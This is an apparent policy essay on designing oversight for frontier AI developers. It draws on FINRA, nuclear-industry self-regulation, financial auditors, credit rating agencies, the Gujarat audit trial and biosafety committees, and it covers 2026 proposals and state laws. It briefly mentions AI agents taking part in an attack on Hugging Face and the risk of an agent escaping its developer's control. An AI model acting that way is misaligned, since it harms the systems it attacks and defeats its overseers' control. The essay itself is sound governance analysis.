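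Promises of secrecy encourage engineers to admit mistakes. The meeting of chief executives at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question a member and impose consequences, but it is not accountable to citizens. The nuclear industry can defend this arrangement because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants and publishes most of what it finds. In the United States, an AI version of INPO would have no equivalent public regulator alongside it.

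### The brokers' regulator

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations that could discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wanted industry bodies to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", as the Cato Institute recounts. In 1975 Congress gave the commission more power to review and change the private bodies' rules. Brokers generally did not have to join such a body until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

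NASD also owned Nasdaq, the market in which many of its members traded. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined dealers' prices for 100 of Nasdaq's most active shares. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. If they were competing freely, odd eighths should have been about as common as even ones, but they hardly ever appeared for 70 of the 100 shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which was the dealers' profit, at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began quoting odd eighths almost at once, and the gap on those shares fell by nearly half.

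In July 1996, 24 dealers settled a price-fixing case brought by the Justice Department. A month later the SEC censured NASD, which had known of the practice and had not properly investigated it. The SEC also found that dealers had harassed competitors who offered better prices. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

NASD had already begun to reduce the industry's control of its board. In FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-101*, NASD proposed a smaller board with a majority from outside the industry. By-laws described in FINRA's *Notice to Members 97-75* required such a majority and at least five public governors. NASD later gave up its ownership of Nasdaq. In 2007 it absorbed the regulatory staff of the New York Stock Exchange and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

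FINRA now reserves 12 seats on its board for public members, ten for the industry and one for its chief executive. Public members must have no significant business tie to the industry. The board itself appoints them from candidates its nominating committee proposes, so voters have no say in the choice, even indirectly. Dan Gallagher, appointed a governor in January 2026, is the chief legal officer of the broker Robinhood and a former SEC commissioner. He holds an industry seat, but careers like his make the boundary between regulators and industry less clear than it looks from the seat numbers.

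FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms. It can compel them to hand over documents and give testimony, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that minor rule changes take effect at once and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

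This structure did not stop Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, from running a vast fraud until 2008. FINRA had authority over his brokerage but not his investment advice business, and the SEC, which had authority over both, also missed the fraud. FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, while cases against small firms rose by 27 per cent, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. The overall fall could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement, but the rise in cases against small firms while the total fell supports their complaint that FINRA treats them more harshly than large ones.

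Some members of Congress want to transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. The head of a company that sells technology to brokers says in The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* that many in the industry would welcome this because the SEC has fewer rules. If he is right, FINRA is stricter than its critics on the left assume. The SEC lost hundreds of staff in 2025 and would struggle to take on thousands of extra examinations a year.

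### How much power a private body may have

The private nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress can hand to bodies like these. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed prices but a government commission approved or changed them. Private bodies may therefore help regulate an industry if they are subordinate to public officials. Courts are still deciding how much supervision that requires.

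The leading case on FINRA involves Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage that had raised its account fee to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine for taking customers' money through such charges, and ordered it to stop. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of violating the order tens of thousands of times and opened a fast-track case that could have expelled it immediately.

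In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but let the rest of FINRA's case continue. The judges reasoned that a brokerage that cannot trade may go out of business before a later review can save it. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, the Washington Examiner reports.

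Courts have applied the same doctrine to horseracing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private body to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the commission could reject the body's rules but not rewrite them. Within six weeks Congress gave the commission that power. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. The New Orleans court accepted the new rulemaking process but rejected the enforcement provisions, because the private body could investigate and charge people with little government control until the end of a case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

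An AI industry body would be legally safest if a public supervisor could rewrite its rules and review severe penalties before they took effect. But waiting for review could leave a dangerous model on sale. Congress could therefore set short deadlines for review and let the supervisor suspend a model in an emergency, since that power would not be delegated to a private body.

### The 2026 proposals

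Google was the first large AI developer to adopt the FINRA structure, in a June 2026 policy paper. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for an industry-funded standards body. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, and it would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Developers would take part voluntarily at first but would later have to do so before releasing a model in the United States. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal.

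The same article reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley would help set safety standards, because banks fear AI-assisted cyberattacks. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it, and officials had not explained who would pay for the body or what it would test.

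The administration was reportedly still considering the idea in early September. The White House agreement that followed is voluntary, so it doesn't create a body with compulsory membership or binding rules.

### Thomas's design

The most detailed plan comes from Mark Thomas, a lawyer. His first version, in April, gave every developer a seat on the board. He changed this three months later in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), partly because one seat per company would make the board too large.

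Any American company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to be a member. The supervising agency would control the threshold, since existing members might otherwise set it to their own advantage. The agency could also designate companies that had arranged their affairs to stay below the threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. For open models, the agency would keep a register of versions that had passed its tests, and only those versions could be deployed in the United States.

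Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI, the federal testing centre. He no longer sees much point in looking for an independent agency, because *Trump v. Slaughter* allows presidents to dismiss such agencies' leaders at will. He would rely on the private board for independence instead. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new governor would need the support of a majority of each group, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

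Technical staff would draft the rules, and the supervisor would have to approve them. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular danger and write its own if the body missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. Thomas took this from two existing systems. Energy regulators can order the body that sets standards for the power grid to address a problem, but he says they cannot punish a poor response. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. He expects companies would usually write a serious rule themselves to avoid having the government write one.

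A separate enforcement staff would audit developers at every stage from selecting training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own employees would use the models. The body could require more tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. Companies could appeal to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court.

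Companies that sell computing power would pay for all this through a levy, within limits set by Congress, and would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that good engineers would each cost about $1 million a year.

| | INPO | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, but every reactor owner joined | Compulsory for brokers | Compulsory for frontier developers |
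| Who chooses the board | Member companies | The board appoints public governors | Both groups of governors must approve a candidate |
| Main sanctions | Bad grades and higher premiums | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Extra tests and monitoring, with the supervisor handling heavier penalties |
| Government approval of rules | None | SEC | A new agency built from CAISI |

### Five hard questions

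A week before Thomas published his full design, Vinh Nguyen and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution set out five problems that any AI version of FINRA would have to solve: access and talent, independence, national security, legitimacy, and measurement.

Thomas is strongest on access and talent. Compulsory tests of internal models would cover the period before release, which most current reviews miss, and a developer could not end them by withdrawing an invitation. A private body could pay salaries that Congress has not allowed a government agency to pay. He concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an agency the same money and freedom to hire, but he doubts it would.

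Thomas's answer on independence is weaker. Nguyen and his co-authors want money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what "safe" means, and industry money to fund only shared testing equipment. Thomas's levy would make the body less dependent on any single developer, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell much of the computing power, also build models or invest in companies that do. The legal minimum and maximum would protect the budget better than the choice of who pays. The rule for choosing governors is harder to defend. A candidate needs the support of a majority of the industry governors, so the developers could block any independent expert they disliked. Letting the independent governors fill their own seats, subject to the supervisor's approval, would remove that veto.

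A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would help an attacker. Thomas excludes foreign companies from membership partly because their staff could not get security clearances. He does not explain how the body would protect what it learned, or how much it would tell the public about tests whose details had to stay secret.

Nguyen and his co-authors doubt that American allies would accept the judgement of an industry-funded American body. They also point out that the public worries about jobs, privacy and inequality, which a body limited to catastrophic risks would ignore. Thomas hopes that countries will eventually recognise one another's tests, an idea he credits to Google. He leaves jobs and copyright to others, which is sensible for a technical regulator but means the body would not settle most of what voters want from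 AI policy.

If there is no reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, no institutional design can provide one. Thomas would let the industry body change its tests quickly, as FINRA does with minor rules. He also favours requirements about a developer's procedures, because auditors can verify procedures more easily than outcomes. Such requirements are enforceable, but a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

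### One body or several

The Cato Institute objects to letting one private organisation set standards, inspect companies, judge them and impose penalties. It argues that such a body could decide which companies survive, so courts and Congress would demand ever closer supervision, and the body would end up as slow as the agency it was meant to replace. The institute calls this the federalisation of self-regulation.

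A recent proposal would shift power from industry bodies to the government. FINRA and the stock exchanges jointly run a database that records trading across the American stock and options markets. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking control of it because governance by 29 owners had been difficult, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The database's operating costs had reached nearly $250 million a year. The SEC answers to Congress more directly than FINRA does, so the change may improve democratic accountability, whatever its effect on speed.

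The Cato Institute would prefer several specialised bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies could develop tests and carry out audits, but a government agency would have to decide on, or at least promptly review, any penalty or ban on release.

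The case for separating testing from punishment is persuasive, and Thomas already leaves the heaviest penalties to the supervisor. Dividing the work by type of risk makes less sense for a general-purpose model. The same model might need clearance from several bodies, and no existing agency is responsible for a danger such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. The institute acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body. Specialised teams inside one organisation would provide much of the same expertise without giving developers that choice.

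### Who appoints the regulators

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns against regulation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president, with the Senate's consent, to appoint people who hold significant federal power. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior officers. FINRA's staff enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in any of these ways. The foundation made the same argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

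If courts accepted this objection, the consequences would reach well beyond AI, but they have so far allowed FINRA to keep operating. The objection is a bigger problem for Thomas's proposal than for FINRA. He wants a board that the president cannot remove, to protect safety rules from changes of government. The more power such a board has, the more it looks like an unaccountable part of the executive branch. If the board could only propose decisions to a supervisor, the legal problem would shrink, but a president who controlled the supervisor could also control the result.

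Thomas published his design a week before Morgan's article, and he discusses private nondelegation but not appointments. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the supervising agency appoint the governors, as it did in 2002 when it created a board to oversee company auditors. The board would lose some independence, but citizens could see more clearly who was responsible when it failed.

In the Washington Examiner, Joseph Hoefer, an executive at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, suggests a different democratic check. Congress would create any compulsory AI body for five years and would need to vote again to keep it. The body would have to show that it had improved security and had not become a cartel for the largest developers. A fixed end date would give companies a reason to delay difficult rules until after that date, so Congress would need to publish an assessment of the body's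 work well before the vote.

### Do AI companies share a fate?

INPO depended on executives who believed that another company's accident could ruin them. AI executives have some reason to believe the same. In June 2026 the government acted against Anthropic's models and soon afterwards asked OpenAI to restrict one of its models. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all AI companies.

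But AI companies also gain from one another's troubles in a way reactor owners did not. A household near Peach Bottom could not easily switch to a better-run electricity company, whereas a business that loses access to one AI model can often move to another within a day. The warning that led to the order against Anthropic came from a competitor, Amazon. Peer inspection would also require companies to show their methods to rivals. For the same reason, Victor expects them to be unwilling to lend their best engineers. He suggests that an AI industry body could hire some of the many engineers who worry about safety and pay them well enough to stay.

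Thomas sees rivalry as an advantage, because each developer will want the body to examine the others. This is plausible when a rule hurts some companies more than others. But the Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, and they protected a practice that was profitable for all of them. If an easier test would benefit every developer, none has a reason to complain. A dozen companies could reach such an understanding more easily than hundreds of dealers did. Thomas wants to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law, so Congress would have to define that cooperation narrowly and let competition officials see the body's meeting records.

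Victor also worries that the US government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene, and that threat makes companies take self-regulation seriously. The June order shows that officials can still stop a model within hours, but no company could have predicted what would trigger it. The reactor owners, by contrast, had a regulator with published rules and the power to close a plant.

A voluntary AI body could start without a new law by collecting reports of accidents and near misses and sending teams to compare companies' safety practices. Like INPO at Peach Bottom, it would have more trouble with a company that ignored its advice. Expulsion is also a more drastic threat in an industry with a dozen members. When FINRA expels one of its 3,200 firms, customers can take their accounts elsewhere, but removing a leading AI developer could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices that had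 built their systems around its models. The company would know that officials were reluctant to do this. The supervisor would need smaller penalties it was prepared to use, such as stopping one training run or delaying one release.

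## Outside auditors and the question of who pays them

A developer that does not want rivals examining its methods can hire an independent auditor instead. Publicly traded American companies already have to hire one to check their accounts, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require something similar for AI safety.

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against a stated standard, such as the rules on when a company may count a sale as income. The auditor gathers evidence, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse or asking a bank to confirm a balance, and then signs an opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules. If the opinion is false because the auditor was careless or dishonest, investors may be able to sue and regulators can bar the auditor from the work. Those risks to the auditor are part of why strangers can trust the opinion.

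The company under audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement known in the bond market as issuer-pays. The investors who rely on the opinion are not the auditor's customers, and an auditor who objects to the accounts may lose next year's fee to a more accommodating competitor. That risk gives auditors a reason to approve questionable accounts even if nobody offers a bribe.

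### Enron and the accounting board

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both its audit and consulting fees. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking questions, Andersen employees shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the jury had received faulty instructions. By then, Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing, even though most of its employees had never worked on Enron.

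The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It moved responsibility for hiring the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and it required the partner in charge to hand over to a colleague after some years. Executives also had to certify the accounts themselves. But the company still paid the auditor and could keep the same firm indefinitely. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, and that Congress did not adopt the idea.

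Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the large audit firms reviewed one another's work. Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding a fee.

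The board's inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones less often. They select some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. If it didn't, they record a deficiency, though the accounts may still be right. The board publishes these findings without naming the companies whose audits were deficient, so an investor can learn that a firm did poor work but not whether it audited her own companies poorly.

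Such inspections are much less useful if audit firms know which files the inspectors will ask for. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from former board employees who had joined KPMG and from a current employee who hoped to work there.

### Top grades for bad mortgages

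Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and divided each security into slices, the safest of which was paid first. The agencies gave many of these slices their highest grade, then downgraded large numbers of them when homeowners stopped paying.

The credit rating agencies had little experience of a nationwide fall in house prices, so some of the damage came from honest error. But a bank could ask several agencies how they were likely to grade a security and hire the one with the most favourable answer. Many buyers needed a high grade to satisfy regulators or their own investment rules, so they had less reason to ask whether it was accurate.

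Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues give some evidence that payment affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency, one that dealt with the business of issuing ratings and one that monitored securities afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if fees influenced judgement.

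In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree that banks would pay them upfront. An agency would then earn something even if the bank disliked its rating, but the bank could still choose a different agency for the next security. During the debate on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea, and it never set up such a system.

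Issuer-pays survived partly because the alternatives also have problems. If investors pay, each has a reason to wait for someone else to buy the rating and then learn the result. Investors who need high ratings may not want strict ones either. Opponents of assignment argued that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would think the government had endorsed the ratings. While Congress was debating the Dodd-Frank Act, researchers in India were testing a way to keep assigned auditors diligent.

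### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules included respectable safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, a stricter rule than the one Congress rejected for American company accounts. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently skipping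 some of them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half stayed under the old system, and the trial changed four things for the others.

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system. The new fee was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
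- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The typical return visit came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the return visits. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

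To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories still using it, without warning the auditors. At those factories, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. A suspicious number of reported readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to seem implausible.

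Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The result also weakens a theory in psychology that auditors cannot be impartial once they are deeply involved with a client, since these auditors could report honestly when they had an incentive to.

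A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely pollution varies between factories). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity, for those far above the limit.

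This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because factories were chosen at random for the new system. But the researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another, since higher pay alone might be wasted on auditors who still take bribes, and random checks alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency. The trial also lasted only two years and ran on money raised for the study. A permanent system would need a levy or a budget, and factories would have longer to learn how to get round it.

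### What a second test can tell you

The return visits in Gujarat could expose a false report because the law set a limit for each pollutant and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. AI safety has no such limit. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator calls issuer-pays ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, but warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Many tests can no longer distinguish between models once they reach the top scores, and evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results.

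Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because one was better at getting that help from it. Paying them for agreeing, as the Gujarat formula would, might lead them to run the same easy test, and an evaluator who found a danger that everyone else had missed would look inaccurate.

Many of a developer's promises are easier to check. A second team could find out whether the company ran a test on the date it claimed, whether employees were already using the model by then, and who could copy the weights. It could also repeat a test on the same version of the model and compare the scores. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally doesn't require an agreed measure of danger, so a government could start doing both now. More than thirty firms audited factories in each year of the Gujarat trial, but fewer organisations are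 able to examine a frontier model, and many of them already work with the companies they would be judging.

Lorica would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products for safety, than the rating agencies. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so its example suggests that testing can still be reliable when the company under test pays for it. But its standards are published, and another laboratory can repeat a test on the same model of toaster. Who pays matters more when outsiders cannot check the result so easily.

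### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, explains that the fee may be the auditor's only financial interest in the developer and cannot depend on the result. But the law lets the developer decide whether to rehire the auditor, so an auditor can still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable report.

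The law is stronger on access. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they publish in redacted form.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In accounting, those words refer to a detailed body of rules, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI. Law firms also describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the act, while DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say it covers the part on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, an auditor would not have to check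 whether the developer had reported safety incidents on time.

In Gujarat the state set the pollution limits, but an Illinois auditor will largely be checking whether a developer followed a framework it wrote for itself. Such audits are still worth doing, since a company can publish an impressive policy and then ignore it. But they also give a cautious developer a reason to promise less, because an auditor could find a breach of any specific commitment.

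The developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the developer must also publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Carahsoft puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A critical report in the newspapers might well cost a frontier developer more than either fine.

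### California sets rules for auditors

California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems, but it does not require any company to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues over harm done by a system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide the case. A developer might pay for an audit to have that evidence, and would prefer a favourable one.

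SB 813 lets these organisations accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Developers can also provide support in kind. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as the agents that had taken part in the attack. The free access may have been the only practical way to review so much material in time. But a developer could give more to evaluators it liked, so independence rules need to cover computing as well as fees.

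The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of a company's AI controls under California law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine systems they helped build, and their staff may not discuss a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such restriction, so job talks can begin as soon as the audit ends.

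AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they could not assess, including important gaps in their access. This could make it harder for a company to present a narrow review as a full clearance, but the report goes to the company and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. But the company that received the audit and the auditor's own staff are best placed to notice that it was weak. The law protects staff who report misconduct, but it does not provide for routine inspections like the accounting board's or return visits like those in Gujarat.

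Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards later audit requirements. California has good reason to decide who counts as an auditor before it makes companies hire one. If it does require audits, it could introduce random inspections of the auditors' work at the same time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports.

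The committee resembles the one that hires a company's financial auditor under Sarbanes-Oxley. It gives the auditor someone to talk to besides the managers whose work is under review, and it is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. But its members are still company directors who owe their positions to shareholders.

Under the accord, the external auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, a weak control that works as designed would pass. The signatories also promise to meet and agree on standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not prescribe a testing method or have the government appoint a common auditor.

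The agreement fits on one page, and the president called its approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). All six companies did accept the principle of an outside audit, and the text acknowledges that laws might one day require the same steps. For now, a company that ignored a bad audit report would break a public promise but not the law.

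| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Standard | What can follow a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Legal pollution limits | The regulator can fine or close the factory |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Largely the developer's own framework | A published summary, and fines if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | Standards the auditor names, with state criteria for recognised auditors | No automatic penalty, though it may matter in court |
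| White House accord | The company | Not specified | The company's controls "operating as intended" | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

### Competing certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private certifiers, and developers could choose among them. Each certifier would write its own safety standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers would not have to join, but those that did could not be sued for injuries or damage resulting from other people's misuse of their models. Developers would lose this protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

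Ball expects a single regulator to become slower and more expensive. Several certifiers could try different methods, perhaps with one specialising in open models and another in AI agents, and developers could compare their costs. Nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier model, so this is a reasonable argument against fixing one method in law.

Developers may shop for the most lenient certifier, as banks shopped for ratings. Ball proposes to deter this with a severe penalty. If a certifier overlooks serious failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits too.

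This gives developers a reason to watch one another, but it may not be enough. Some banks kept large amounts of the highly rated mortgage securities and lost heavily on them, so a shared risk of disaster did not stop the shopping for ratings. An easy audit saves a developer money every year, and the disaster may never happen. The commission might also be reluctant to revoke a certifier's licence. With so few frontier developers, there may be only two or three certifiers, and revoking one licence could remove the protection of half the industry. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument that the commission should keep for serious misconduct.

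His plan could keep several certifiers without letting developers choose among them. The commission would assign a certifier to each developer for a fixed term and pay it from a levy on the industry, like the one that funds the accounting board. A second certifier would repeat part of the work without warning. Certifiers could still try different methods, and the commission would learn which found problems that others had missed. Certifiers would no longer compete on price, but in Gujarat the cheapest audits were often those in which the auditor had not taken all the measurements. The revised FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also provides for assigned evaluators.

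## Conditions on research money and checks by suppliers

American laboratories that study dangerous microbes answer mainly to whoever funds their research. Congress has never passed a general law on the safety of biological experiments, but the government attaches safety rules to its grants, and a university that breaks them can lose its funding. Since 2010 the government has also asked companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. Both methods reach thousands of laboratories without posting an inspector in each. Their counterparts in AI are conditions in government contracts and customer checks by companies that rent out computing power.

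### From Asilomar to the biosafety committee

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. The Manhattan Project had worked at remote sites, but biologists could do these experiments on a benchtop in a city, as Issues in Science and Technology points out. Researchers largely complied with the request.

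About 150 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its June 1976 guidelines on their proposals. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. For riskier work, they also required weakened strains that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They banned a few kinds of experiment.

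The guidelines also relied on local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees. A researcher who wants to modify a virus tells the committee which organism and genes she will use and how she will contain them. The committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. The committee starts from the organism's risk group, which runs from 1 (harmless to healthy adults) to 4 (serious disease that usually has no treatment). It also considers how the change might alter that risk and whether the laboratory and its staff are suitable. Low-risk work can start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, most other work needs the committee's approval first, and a few experiments also need approval from the NIH.

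If a researcher ignores the rules, NIH can end the grant, cut off the institution's other funding for such work, or require its own approval for every project. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission. He lost federal grants and his post as division head.

Committee members understand the work and can easily see it in person, but most are judging colleagues whose grants help fund their shared employer. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked nearly 400 committees for their minutes and found that some rarely met or kept almost no records.

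In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The new policy, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural disease agents as well as modified ones. It would apply to all such research at any institution that takes NIH money, whoever pays for the project. One committee member could approve some lower-risk work on behalf of the rest, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Institutions would have to publish their committee's membership and their accident reports online. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

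### Who was missing from Asilomar

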